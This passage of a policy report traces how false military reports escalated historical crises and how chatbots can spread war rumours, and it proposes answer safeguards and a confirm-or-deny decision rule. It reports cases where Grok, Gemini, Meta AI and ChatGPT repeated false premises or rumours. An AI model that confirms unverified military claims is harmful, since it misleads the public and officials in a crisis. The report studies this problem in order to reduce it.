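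The rumours may not have caused the call-up. On 21 May Czechoslovakia's envoy in Paris, Štefan Osuský, told the US ambassador that his government had decided on it about a week earlier because it had too few men on the German border (Bullitt, *The Ambassador in France (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State*). In Prague, the general staff gave the German military attaché three different explanations: an exercise, the restoration of order in the border areas, and protection against a German attack. Perhaps the government had already planned to call up the reservists and the rumours made it act sooner.

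The crisis had its most serious effect on Hitler. Foreign newspapers reported that he had backed down, although he had not been about to attack that weekend. A 20 May draft of his plan for invading Czechoslovakia ruled out an unprovoked attack in the immediate future. The version he signed on 30 May began with his "unalterable decision to smash Czechoslovakia by military action in the near future".

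Hitler was already moving toward war, so that change is weaker evidence than it looks that a false report made war more likely. Hermann draws on the diary of propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels, who recorded in March that Hitler had told the Sudeten German leader to demand more than Prague could give. When the call-up began, Goebbels wrote that Hitler would soon act in earnest. The crisis probably affected the timing of Hitler's plans more than their aim.

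Britain and France were so alarmed at how close war had seemed that they pressed Czechoslovakia harder for concessions. In September they agreed at Munich that Germany could take the Sudetenland.

### The Soviet warning of 1967

On 13 May 1967 the Soviet Union warned Egypt that Israel was massing about 11 brigades to attack Syria. Elbahtimy's *Did the Soviet Union Deliberately Instigate the 1967 War* uses Egyptian sources to trace how the warning arrived. Anwar Sadat, then speaker of the Egyptian parliament, heard it during a stop in Moscow. Egyptian intelligence and the foreign ministry received it separately in Cairo. President Gamal Abdel Nasser therefore had three messages, which may have made the warning seem well supported, but all three repeated the same false claim from the Soviet government.

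The claim was plausible. Israeli leaders had publicly threatened to retaliate if Syria kept supporting cross-border raids, and Western correspondents in Israel expected an attack sooner or later, according to *The June War* (Parker, 1992). Parker was political counsellor at the US embassy in Cairo during the crisis. Egypt had a defence pact with Syria, so an Israeli attack on Syria would have forced Egypt to fight or abandon an ally.

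Egypt mobilised on 14 May. In his order, its military commander, Field Marshal Abd al-Hakim Amer, justified the move into the Sinai peninsula by citing "reliable reports" of huge Israeli troop concentrations. The order appears in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Egypt's Statement on Troop Movements into Sinai* (1967).

#### What the chief of staff found

That same day the Egyptian chief of staff, General Muhammad Fawzi, went to Syria to coordinate military plans. He returned on 15 May and told Amer that he had found no sign of Israeli concentrations. The Syrians were on a lower level of alert than he would have expected if they believed an attack was coming. Fawzi wrote in his memoirs that Amer did not react. Fawzi began to suspect that the Israeli brigades were not Amer's only reason for mobilising, or even the main one.

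The mobilisation continued, and Fawzi helped carry it out. On the evening of 16 May, the commander of the UN peacekeepers received a letter from him asking them to leave their observation posts on the border. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, Fawzi explained that Egyptian troops were in Sinai to be ready if Israel attacked any Arab country. This reason applied whether or not Israeli brigades were massing that week.

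Israel, the United States and the UN secretary-general also denied the report. Parker points out that Egypt could have publicly claimed credit on 15 or 16 May for deterring Israel with its deployment, then called everything off. Instead it demanded on 18 May that the whole UN force withdraw, and a few days later it closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli ships. Nasser knew that this would make war very likely. People who later recalled his estimate at the time put it anywhere from 50% to 100%.

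#### What Nasser and Amer wanted

One explanation is that they had been waiting for an excuse. Fawzi recalled that both men had told him before 1967 that they wanted to use any international or regional crisis to get rid of the UN force. On 26 May Nasser told Arab trade unionists that he had been authorized to carry out such a plan, and that the right time came when Syria was threatened.

The other explanation is that they blundered into the confrontation by believing the warning, reacting as they usually did, and then going much further than they had intended because their first moves were so popular. Four days before he spoke to the trade unionists, Nasser had told air force officers, "We had no plan before 13 May". Parker finds the two explanations equally plausible, and both men died without settling the matter.

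The two explanations can be combined. The Soviet warning may have started the mobilisation, while ambition and public acclaim kept it going after Fawzi returned. That would explain why Egypt moved so quickly on 14 May and why Amer had so little interest in Fawzi's findings a day later. It would also mean the false report mattered most during the first day or two.

The warning was not enough by itself to start a war. In May 1966 the Soviet Union protested to Israel about alleged troop concentrations near Syria, and Soviet newspapers reported them, but no war followed. By 1967 Syria and Egypt had their pact, border clashes had worsened, and Arab critics had been mocking Nasser for sheltering behind the UN force.

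#### Whether Moscow lied

Historians also disagree about the Soviet motive. Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez argue that the Soviet Union manipulated events to bring about a war. A CIA study concluded that the more active policy Moscow adopted in mid-1966 had contributed significantly to the tension before the war, which is a much weaker claim.

When Parker went to Moscow in 1990, Soviet officials told him that the report had come through their own intelligence system. They said that nobody had evaluated it properly, that senior people believed it because it fitted their preconceptions about Israel, and that the Soviets had passed it to Egypt as a friendly gesture. This account is convenient for the officials who gave it, but Parker considers it at least as plausible as a conspiracy.

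Elbahtimy supports the less sinister view with Egyptian minutes of talks in Moscow later that month. On 26 May the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told Egypt's defence minister that Egypt had won politically and militarily and that this was enough. A Soviet diplomat privately pleaded with the Egyptians not to start a war. By then Moscow was trying to stop the crisis it had helped to start, whatever it had wanted on 13 May.

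#### How Israel responded

The Israelis had not massed troops near Syria, so they were puzzled when the Egyptian army entered Sinai in daylight. An Israeli account published by the Washington Institute, a US think tank, describes a debate over whether Nasser was serious or only posturing. The Israeli army took the deployment as a serious threat. After the war, Israel found an Egyptian order dated 18 May for an offensive to cut off the southern Negev desert and take the port of Eilat.

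The false report of Israeli troops on the Syrian border had therefore helped bring Egyptian troops to Israel's border. American pressure delayed an Israeli attack by about a week, according to Parker, but Israel struck on 5 June. By then its leaders were reacting to a real army and blockade, so proving the original report false would no longer have helped.

On 6 June Nasser and Amer falsely accused the United States of taking part in the Israeli attack. Israel had flown twice as many sorties as the Egyptian military thought it could, and an Egyptian official told Parker that it must therefore have had American and British help. Egypt broke off diplomatic relations with the United States. The accusation brought no new army into the war, but many people still believed in American collusion 25 years later.

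### The missile in Przewodów, 2022

On 15 November 2022, during a large Russian attack on Ukraine, a missile landed in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border, and killed two men. Poland belongs to NATO, so a Russian attack there could have drawn the alliance into the war. The Associated Press (AP), a US news agency, cited an unnamed senior US intelligence official in reporting that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland.

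The AP's journalists had discussed the claim for only about ten minutes. In internal messages that the news site Semafor later published, one editor wrote that they could not imagine a US intelligence official being wrong about it. News organisations around the world repeated the report. That evening Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also blamed Russia and called for action.

NATO's leaders were more cautious. The Pentagon said it could not corroborate the report. Poland called an emergency meeting, put some units on higher alert and summoned the Russian ambassador, but its foreign ministry described the missile as Russian-made without saying who had fired it. Within hours, President Biden said the missile's trajectory made a launch from Russia unlikely. The next day, Poland's president and NATO's secretary-general said it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile that had gone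 astray. The AP withdrew its story and dismissed the reporter.

The distinction between "Russian-made" and "Russian" was crucial because Ukraine's air defences also used Soviet-designed missiles. A newspaper headline or a chatbot's summary could easily omit it.

### What separated escalation from restraint

| Case | Who vouched for the report | How soon somebody checked | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
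| Dogger Bank, 1904 | Russian agents and a Russian transport | Another division had just checked | Two deaths, a crisis with Britain and an inquiry |
| Air raids, 1914 | German authorities and newspapers | Within about a day | A war Germany had already decided on |
| May Crisis, 1938 | Czechoslovak intelligence | Two or three days | Partial mobilisation, and an earlier date for Hitler's war |
| Sinai, 1967 | The Soviet government | One day | Mobilisation continued, and war came three weeks later |
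| Przewodów, 2022 | An unnamed US official, through the AP | Within a day | Higher alert but no retaliation |

These five famous cases can help show how similar reports came to have such different effects, but they cannot show how often false reports lead to escalation. Historians remember them because something happened afterwards, while a rumour that an official dismissed would have left little trace.

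Trust in the source mattered a great deal. Egypt depended on the Soviet Union for weapons and training, while American credibility in Cairo was at its lowest ever, according to Parker. Egypt received the false claim from a friendly government and the correct denial from governments it distrusted. In 2022 the claim also came from a source with authority, but NATO's leaders had their own tracking data, so they did not have to choose between the word of an anonymous official and a Russian denial.

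Motive probably mattered even more, as the Nazi government's response to another rumour suggests. In March 1938 Sudeten German leaders claimed that Czechoslovakia was arming Czech civilians in German-speaking areas. The story would have made excellent propaganda, but Hermann found that Goebbels thought it exaggerated and had the press suppress it. The German envoy in Prague obtained a denial from the Czechoslovak foreign minister and dismissed the claim as a rumour, and the foreign ministry in Berlin accepted his conclusion. Goebbels was busy with the April referendum on the annexation of Austria and did not want a crisis yet. In May, when Hitler wanted a harder line, Goebbels had the press cover border incidents prominently.

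Time to check a false report was necessary to prevent harm, but it was not enough. Rozhestvensky thought he had only seconds, and a few more seconds with the searchlight might have saved the fishermen. Amer's own chief of staff gave him an answer within a day, but war still began three weeks later. The hoax call to Pakistan's president in 2008 and the false intelligence about a Chinese ship in 2026 ended better because the people who learned of the error acted on it.

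Governments could also talk to one another in most of these crises. In 1904 this let Britain and Russia agree to an inquiry and wait for the facts instead of fighting. In 1938 British diplomats could ask Berlin directly about the rumours, although a German denial was worth little so soon after the annexation of Austria. In 1967 President Johnson sent letters to Nasser, but according to Nasser's foreign minister, Nasser dismissed Johnson's professions of friendship as insincere.

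Leaders who withheld judgement in public found it easier to change course. If Biden had blamed Russia on the first night, he would have had to retract the accusation the next day or defend it against his own evidence. Amer told his whole army on 14 May that the reports were reliable. To call off the mobilisation on Fawzi's word, he would have needed another explanation, though he could have claimed that Egypt had deterred Israel.

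### Cause or pretext

A false report causes a decision if leaders would have decided differently without it. It is a pretext if they had already decided and used the report to justify themselves. Leaders who acted because they believed the report have a reason to stop when somebody disproves it, so ignoring the correction or looking for another excuse suggests that the report was a pretext.

By this test, the belief that torpedo boats were present caused the firing in 1904, because Rozhestvensky signalled his ships not to fire on trawlers as soon as he recognised one. The air raids reported in 1914 were a pretext, because the advance through Belgium did not depend on them. The 2022 report led to emergency meetings and a higher alert, but nobody in NATO used it as a reason to attack.

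The test is less decisive for 1967. Amer's indifference to Fawzi's findings suggests the report was a pretext, but leaders may also continue because stopping would be embarrassing or a crowd is cheering them on. Egyptian troops were already marching through Cairo by 15 May. The government might have sincerely believed the report on the 13th and still have been unwilling to accept on the 15th that it was false.

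The 1938 rumours affected each country differently. They may have caused the Czechoslovak call-up or only hastened it. The crisis irritated Hitler at the time, and he later used it as an excuse, telling the Reichstag in January 1939 that an intolerable provocation had led him to commit himself to an invasion. German newspapers had accused Britain and France of inventing the whole crisis, according to a report of 25 May 1938 headed *German Version*. Each side could use the same false report as evidence of the other's bad faith.

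Pretexts can still be dangerous. A government that wants a war may have to wait until its public or its allies will accept the war, and a false report can shorten that wait. By claiming that French bombs had fallen, Germany could present an invasion as self-defence.

### Whether wars start by accident

Many historians and political scientists doubt that wars begin by mistake. The historian Marc Trachtenberg disputes the best-known example, that governments lost control in 1914 once their armies began to mobilise. He argues that the leaders understood that mobilisation meant war and went ahead anyway. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found that only three of the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 began because one side expected the other to attack almost immediately. They were the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the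 1967 Arab-Israeli war.

True accidents, too, very rarely lead even to international crises, according to Lebow (1978) in *Accidentes y Crisis*, a Spanish translation of an article on the Dogger Bank. Many studies during the 1980s nevertheless examined how an unintended incident might start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, according to Bouchard (1988) in *Accidents and Crises*. NATO's actions in 2022 also fit Lin-Greenberg's argument that leaders hold back when the stakes are high.

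The war of 1967 is the hardest case for the sceptics, since it is on Reiter's short list and followed a false report. In *The Inevitable Conflict*, Karsh disputes the conventional view that the war was an unwanted accident that began when Nasser believed the false Soviet warning. If Egypt and Israel would have fought sooner or later, the warning affected only the date. Parker also writes that Egypt confronted Israel knowingly, after badly misjudging the strength of both armies. That was also a misperception, but a much larger one than an error about 11 brigades.

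The sceptics are probably right that a false report almost never starts a war by itself, and none of these five did. But counting only wars misses most of the harm. The fishermen died in 1904 although Britain and Russia stayed at peace, and Czechoslovakia came under more pressure after May 1938 although nobody had invaded it. The timing of a war can also matter, because a year later different leaders may be in office or a better agreement may be in place.

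Reiter's explanation of why pre-emptive wars are rare also suggests how false reports might make them more common. He argues that states hesitate to strike first partly because they would look like the aggressor and lose support at home and abroad. If the public believes the enemy or its ally has already attacked, it may see a first strike as retaliation, which would give the state less reason to hesitate.

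### How chatbots compare with the older sources

A chatbot that confirms a rumour passes on a plausible report without properly evaluating it and makes it sound more certain than the evidence allows, which is roughly what Soviet officials say they did in 1967. Agreement among chatbots can also mislead, since three chatbots may all have found the same article, much as Nasser received one Soviet claim through three channels. Like the AP's editors in 2022, a user may accept an answer because the source seems too well informed to be wrong.

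Chatbots are faster than the AP, which took about ten minutes to publish its mistake. Grok typically replies in less than one. Chatbots also reach many more people directly, on both sides of a border, than the Soviet warning did. It went to a handful of Egyptian officials, who could at least ask one another about it.

Most chatbot answers are private, so an error may go unnoticed. The AP could publicly withdraw its story, and the outlets that had repeated it could then correct theirs. Goebbels could suppress a rumour with one instruction to the German press. Wrong chatbot answers usually get no such correction, and other governments cannot see those answers.

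The greatest difference is that a chatbot has no official standing. Moscow's warning to Egypt about Israel also implied that a superpower was on Egypt's side. A government that vouches for a report risks its reputation and may have to help an ally that acts on the report. A chatbot offers no such support, so a cabinet has much less reason to mobilise in response to its answers.

However, a chatbot's lack of official standing might make it more persuasive to ordinary people. In 1967, Egyptians had reason to distrust American denials because of their source. A chatbot may seem to belong to neither side, although a company in one country built it and its answer may come from a newspaper in another.

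## Safeguards for answers given during a crisis

A chatbot can safely answer a question about a war rumour before anyone knows whether the rumour is true. It must first say that no reliable source has confirmed the claim, then explain where the claim came from and what evidence would settle it. Experiments and audits support parts of this approach, but apparently nobody has tested all of it during a real crisis.

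### What a safer answer contains

When someone asks about foreign military involvement, a safer chatbot would do six things:

1. **Recognise a fast-moving military claim.** Any question about recent attacks or movements of troops and weapons should trigger a web search. ChatGPT probably skipped this step when it denied that US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro.
2. **Correct a false premise in the first sentence.** If the user asks why China sent weapons, the reply should open by saying that nobody has confirmed that it did.
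3. **Trace reports to their original source.** Five articles that cite one newspaper count as one report. If the newspaper relied on a post on X and checked nothing, it adds nothing to the post.
4. **Separate what is confirmed, disputed and unconfirmed.** It may be confirmed that a plane took off, disputed where it landed, and unconfirmed what it carried.
5. **Give the time of the last check.** A screenshot of the answer may still be circulating days later, when the facts have changed.
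6. **Say what would settle the matter.** For a flight this might be a landing record, and for a missile its tracked path.

Software can already do something like the first step. In 2021 Google announced that it had trained its search systems to detect when a topic was changing quickly and a range of sources had not yet covered it. In those cases, searchers see a notice that reliable sources may need time to add information. Google began with English-language searches in the United States. Its announcement included no figures on whether the notice made people less likely to believe false claims.

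Some evidence supports putting the verdict first. In experiments by He and colleagues, the chatbot gave its verdict first and lowered trust in false headlines. But the researchers did not test a version with the verdict at the end, so the result doesn't show how much the position mattered.

Chatbots can sometimes trace a claim to its source. In a July 2026 test that NPR ran with NewsGuard, ChatGPT pointed out that the signature counts for a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, and that nobody had publicly audited them. Grok usually gives readers less information for checking a claim, since most of the answers in *Fact-check?* named no source.

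Links alone are not enough, because the linked page may not support the answer. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) checked 98,020 claims in the AI summaries that appear above Google's search results. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. About 4% conflicted with the cited page, and another 7% did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve. Summaries with better sources were not much more faithful to them.

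Having a chatbot recheck its answer may catch some of these errors. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots usually improve their answer when he asks them to look at the evidence and sources again. A company could make its chatbot do this automatically for military claims, though Caulfield's advice is based on experience rather than a controlled test.

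The wording of an uncertain answer also matters, because a hurried reader may take "It is possible that" for a weak yes. Saying that no reliable source has confirmed the claim is probably safer. But if the claim is true, even that wording can make readers trust it less, as an "unverifiable" verdict did with true headlines in one of the studies by He and colleagues.

No direct evidence supports the last two steps, but they add only a sentence or two to the answer and give the reader a reason to come back later.

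### The cargo-plane question on three dates

Suppose a user had asked in June 2025 why China was flying weapons to Iran. The three answers below are invented, but they use only information that was public at the time.

On the morning of 15 June, when Grok told a user that the landing looked like a secret military operation, a safer answer might have been:

> No reliable source has confirmed that China has flown weapons to Iran. The claim comes from posts on X that show a plane icon over Iran on the tracking site Flightradar24. The plane belongs to Cargolux, a Luxembourg cargo airline. When the site loses a plane's signal, it shows an estimated position, so the icon does not prove that the plane entered Iran. The full flight record could show where the plane landed. Last checked: 06:30 UTC, 15 June.

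By the evening of 17 June, The Telegraph had published its article, and the denial from Cargolux was two days old:

> The claim that China has flown weapons to Iran is disputed, and the evidence for it is weak. The Telegraph reported it today, using flight-tracking data. Cargolux, which operates the planes, said on Sunday that none of its flights had entered Iranian airspace. Flightradar24 has warned that positions outside its coverage are estimates and may be wrong. Articles that cite The Telegraph add no separate evidence. Records of the planes landing in Turkmenistan and taking off again would settle where they went. This information was last checked at 18:00 UTC on 17 June.

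On 20 June the chatbot could also use France 24's fact-check from the previous day:

> No, these flights do not show that China sent weapons to Iran. They were commercial Cargolux flights to Luxembourg with a stop in Turkmenistan. France 24 found that the claim came from people misreading estimated positions on a tracking map, and Cargolux has denied it. The newspaper reports rely on the same tracking data. This does not rule out Chinese help by another route. A record of one of these planes landing in Iran would change this answer, which was last checked at 12:00 UTC on 20 June.

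How easily a chatbot can answer depends on the exact question. In the test that Lin describes, the question was only whether Flightradar24's data showed what was claimed. A chatbot could have answered no on 15 June, because an estimated position doesn't show where a plane went. Whether China had sent weapons at all was a much harder question.

A chatbot that could search flight records as easily as news articles might have ruled out the landing while newspapers were still asking about it.

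### When to confirm, deny or say "unconfirmed"

A simple rule can turn the probability that a claim is true into a choice between the three answers. Suppose that a false confirmation does 20 units of harm, a false denial does 5, and an answer of "unconfirmed" does 1, because it leaves the user without a firm answer. If p is the probability that the claim is true, the expected costs are:

- Confirm: 20 × (1 − p)
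- Deny: 5 × p
- Say "unconfirmed": 1

Confirming has an expected loss below 1 only when p is above 95%, and denying has one below 1 only when p is below 20%. Between those limits the chatbot should say "unconfirmed". At 50%, for example, the expected loss is 10 for confirming and 2.5 for denying.

For any costs, the chatbot should confirm above 1 − u ÷ c and deny below u ÷ d. Here c is the cost of a false confirmation, d the cost of a false denial and u the cost of "unconfirmed". Changing the costs moves the limits:

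| False confirmation | False denial | "Unconfirmed" | Confirm above | Deny below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 95% | 20% |
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 99% | 20% |
| 20 | 30 | 1 | 95% | 3.3% |
| 20 | 5 | 2 | 90% | 40% |
| 20 | 5 | 4 | 80% | 80% |

In the table's last row, the two limits are equal, so "unconfirmed" is never the better choice. The harms assumed in that row might be realistic for a question that somebody has to act on immediately. But a family asking whether bombers are approaching their town would also suffer far more from a false denial than that row allows for.

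Under the original penalties, if only 5% of rumours about secret arms shipments are true, the chatbot should deny every such rumour immediately, without looking for evidence. Out of 1,000 rumours, 50 would be true, so denying them all would incur a total penalty of 250, compared with 1,000 for calling them all unconfirmed. By this standard, the answer for 15 June was too cautious. A chatbot that denied every such rumour would have been right about the cargo planes, but it would also have wrongly denied every real shipment.

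A company that wants its chatbot to deny rumours only on evidence can set a higher penalty for false denials. With a penalty of 30, the chatbot denies a claim only when the probability that it is true is below 3.3%, so it would need specific evidence against a typical arms rumour before denying it. That seems reasonable for claims of foreign military involvement, since a government or traveller that wrongly dismisses a real intervention may be badly unprepared.

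A chatbot can wrongly confirm a claim if it counts copies of one report as independent evidence. If one newspaper report raises the probability of an arms rumour from 5% to 16%, five independent reports of the same quality would raise it to 97%, which is above the upper limit and enough to confirm. If the five reports were copies of one article, the probability would still be only 16%, but a chatbot that mistook them for independent reports would confirm the rumour.

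Nobody has measured these harms, and they would differ from one crisis to another. A chatbot may also estimate the probability badly, and if its estimates are too high, it will confirm too many rumours even if the limits are right.

### Refusals, official denials and late caveats

Companies could avoid false confirmations by having chatbots refuse every question about an ongoing war, but people would then look elsewhere, and ordinary search results did worse than chatbots in NPR's comparison. Some would probably go back to the post that prompted their question. No study in this field seems to have tracked what users do after a refusal.

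A refusal without a reason can also confuse people. ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026) describes Australian searches for which Google showed only a message that no AI Overview was available. Searchers could not tell whether reliable information was lacking, the system had failed or Google had chosen not to answer. An "unconfirmed" answer is more useful because it includes what is known.

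Official denials are weak evidence, because states that intervene secretly usually deny it, and Carson's work suggests that even their rivals may help to hide it. Suppose that governments issue denials in 95% of cases where they have secretly sent weapons or other supplies, and in 98% of cases where they have not. A denial would then lower the probability of a secret shipment from 20% to only about 19.5%.

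Records that outsiders can check are much stronger evidence. Suppose the flight history shows a landing in Turkmenistan for 95% of the planes that went there, and for 2% of those that secretly went to Iran. Such a record would lower the same 20% probability to about 0.5%. The statement from Cargolux falls between a bare denial and such a record. The airline had an interest in denying the story, but it made a specific claim about its flights that others could test. A chatbot should report denials and say who made them, but it should rely mainly on evidence that outsiders can check.

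Caveats can fail because people don't reach them. This may have happened with Meta AI's answer about Ukrainian soldiers, where the caveat came in the sixth paragraph. Morgan Wack told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing, but doubted that they excuse an answer that first repeats disinformation several times. This is his judgement, which an experiment could easily test by giving readers the same answer with the warning in either the first or the last sentence.

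### OpenAI's rules

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave and is the most detailed set of rules considered here. Under the October 2025 version, the facts in an answer should not change with the wording of the question. When the model lacks confidence, it should search for more information, hedge, or explain that it can't give a confident answer, especially if an error could cause real harm.

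The Spec also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Like the decision rule, it treats a wrong answer as worse than none. But the ranking doesn't show how much worse, and it doesn't distinguish a false confirmation from a false denial.

One of OpenAI's examples resembles a war rumour in that it concerns an unconfirmed report. A user asks why one company wants to buy another. The approved answer mentions reports of the interest, suggests possible reasons, and ends by noting that neither company has confirmed it. OpenAI rejects both an answer that treats the plan as fact and one that dismisses everything as speculation.

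The order of the approved answer would be risky for a war rumour, because a reader who asks why China sent weapons would see a list of plausible motives before learning that nobody had confirmed the shipment. OpenAI may have noticed a similar problem. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an update to the Spec on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

The rule about expressing uncertainty is also only a guideline, the Spec's lowest level of authority. Users can override a guideline, even unintentionally, so someone who insists on a one-word answer about a rumour may get one.

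OpenAI has measured how closely its models follow the Spec, though not in a crisis. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested them on 596 short conversations covering the whole document. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the answers, including its own. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the conversations are mostly simple and everyday, and the scores give no extra weight to important rules.

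A model can evidently comply well in general and still answer loaded questions unsafely. GPT-5 scored at least 82% on OpenAI's evaluation, depending on the version, but it accepted 64% of the false premises in the experiment by Suzgun and colleagues.

### Google's limits on AI summaries

Google's main safeguard is to leave some searches without an AI summary. Google's *AI Overviews* (2024) says that the company aimed not to show summaries for "hard news topics", where freshness and factual accuracy are important. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) says more cautiously that summaries "may not appear" for current events or breaking stories. It adds that Google has tried to keep them off searches with little good information available. AI Mode, a separate and more conversational search feature, was also more likely to return ordinary links for questions about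 current events.

Outside measurements of this limit vary widely. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Show Less Often For Breaking News* (2026) reports that the analytics company Newzdash found very few summaries for breaking news. A year earlier, the Australian researcher Shir Weinbrand found far more in political and news searches.

| Source of the figure | Searches | Share with an AI Overview |
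|---|---|---|
| ADM+S Centre | Politics and news, Australia, April to June 2025 | Nearly half |
| Search Engine Roundtable | Breaking news and major headlines, March 2026 | 5.4% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches on all topics, March and April 2026 | 13.7% |
| NPR | 30 questions about state-backed falsehoods, July 2026 | 27 of 30 |

The phrasing of the search probably explains part of the difference. Xu and colleagues found summaries on 64.7% of searches phrased as questions, but on only 9.5% of other searches. Google may therefore show no summary to someone who types "Iran cargo plane" but show one to someone who asks whether China sent the plane, as people checking a rumour are likely to do. NPR's stories were also up to seven months old, so Google may no longer have treated them as breaking news.

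The limit may also be loosening. Search Engine Roundtable's *AI Overviews Showing For Breaking News More Often And Above Top Stories* advises news publishers to watch for the change.

Withholding a search summary is easier to defend than having a chatbot refuse, because the summaries in NPR's test did worse than ordinary search results. The case for withholding is stronger for Microsoft Bing than for Google, whose summaries were more accurate. Microsoft has since stopped showing summaries for the failed searches that NPR reported to it, but that doesn't help with new rumours.

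Google also says that its summaries show only information that high-quality web results support. This rule might not have stopped the cargo-plane rumour on 17 June 2025, when a national newspaper had just published it. The limits apply to Google Search, not to the separate Gemini chatbot, which repeated the claim three days later.

### Grok in wartime

xAI, the company behind Grok, appears to have published no rules for how Grok should answer questions about a war. X introduced a wartime rule on 3 March 2026, but it covers users. According to 404 Media, X would stop sharing revenue with people who posted AI-generated war footage without a label, and would exclude repeat offenders permanently. Channels TV's *AI Fakes About Iran-US War Swirl On X Despite Policy Crackdown* describes how fake videos, including some of captured American soldiers, continued to spread.

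Grok's general instructions are only partly helpful. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that in July 2025 xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. The Decoder found that Grok 4's instructions also called for sources representing all parties on contentious subjects. Hearing from both sides is useful when they dispute an air strike, but it doesn't establish where their claims came from. Distrust of the media could also lead Grok to discount a careful fact-check along with a careless newspaper report. xAI may have changed these instructions since.

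Elon Musk recommended Grok for fact-checking during the war with Iran, according to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*. X's head of product said 2 March 2026 was the platform's busiest day ever. X now limits Grok's replies to paying subscribers when demand is high, according to *Fact-check?*. In a crisis, this limit would reduce the number of wrong answers but leave many users with only the rumour.

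### Fact-checks that chatbots can find

Fact-checkers who publish quickly can improve chatbots' answers without help from the chatbot companies. In a September 2026 analysis, ASL19 reports that its Persian-language service, Factnameh, published 92 fact-checks and investigations between 28 February and 8 April. Grok mentioned Factnameh in 214 replies on the second day of the war alone. Some posts falsely claimed that footage of the bombed school in Minab came from Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeatedly cited its findings to users who asked.

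ASL19 did not compare these replies with similar ones that lacked a fact-check, so the analysis can't show how many errors Factnameh prevented. Full Fact's before-and-after trial is better evidence, because several of the corrected answers cited the charity's articles. Some errors remained after publication, so a fast fact-check reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

Some fact-checkers block the programs that collect pages for AI systems, which makes their work harder for chatbots to find. ASL19 cites a global survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations did this and another 22.6% did not know whether they did. It recommends that fact-checkers check whether they are blocking these programs and label their pages with ClaimReview, a standard format that lets software identify the claim and the verdict.

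Fact-checkers also publish much less about claims that turn out to be true. According to *Fact-check?*, "true" or "mostly true" verdicts make up 11% of articles by PolitiFact and 29% of those by Snopes, two American fact-checking sites. Community Notes cannot display notes that confirm a post, so X showed none of the 2,981 confirming notes that volunteers had written about the posts in the study. A chatbot checking a report of a real arms shipment may therefore find little to confirm it. During a crisis, a short article confirming a true report could prevent false denials, just as a debunking prevents false confirmations.

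Full Fact says no independent body systematically checks whether chatbots are accurate, timely and consistent, so it is also developing a benchmark for their accuracy. For crises, the benchmark would be most useful if it included true reports as well as false ones and tested the ordinary consumer products within hours of a claim appearing.

### European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 has two provisions for crises. Article 36 lets the European Commission require very large online platforms and search engines to assess whether their services contribute significantly to a serious threat, and to take measures against it. A board of national regulators must first recommend this, and each company chooses its own measures. Under Article 48, companies and authorities can draw up voluntary crisis protocols, for example to display official information prominently.

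Neither article mentions chatbots. Both apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has formally designated. X, Google Search and Bing are all designated, so the articles probably cover Grok's replies on X and the AI summaries in search results. It is less clear whether they cover separate chatbot apps. By OpenAI's own count, ChatGPT's search feature passed 45 million EU users in 2025, but the articles apply to a service only after the Commission designates it.

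The articles also apply only to threats to public security or health in the EU, so a conflict like the 2025 one between India and Pakistan might not qualify. That conflict lasted four days, and the Article 36 procedure could easily take longer. There is no public evidence that either article has made a chatbot's answers safer.

### Checks inside and between governments

Governments need their own safeguards, since a false claim can reach them through their staff. If the report had marked the passages written by AI and attached the original intercepts, the officials who called off the boarding of the Chinese ship could have learned sooner that the analyst had used a chatbot. A second analyst could then have compared those passages with the intercepts before anyone sent aircraft.

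Some of this is already official policy in the United States. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and to separate evidence from judgement. CNN's sources warned of pressure to work faster, so giving analysts time to follow the existing rules may matter more than adding a new one. One near miss is not enough to show which check would work best. Civilian offices could make a modest start by banning the phrase "according to reports" from briefings and requiring the name of the first source.

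Direct lines between governments help with rumours that neither side can check alone. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. On 8 June, two days after Nasser had falsely accused the United States of joining the Israeli attack, Israeli forces struck an American ship, the *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast. President Johnson sent aircraft towards the scene and used the line to tell the Soviet premier that they were only going to investigate. Moscow passed the message on to Nasser.

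Nobody can know whether the Soviet Union or Egypt would otherwise have mistaken those aircraft for an attack. But the message came from the country whose involvement was in doubt, while the planes were still in the air. In a crisis over a rumoured arms shipment, the most useful direct line may likewise be the one to the supposed supplier. Besides denying the rumour, that government can supply the flight number and invite the other side to check where the plane landed.
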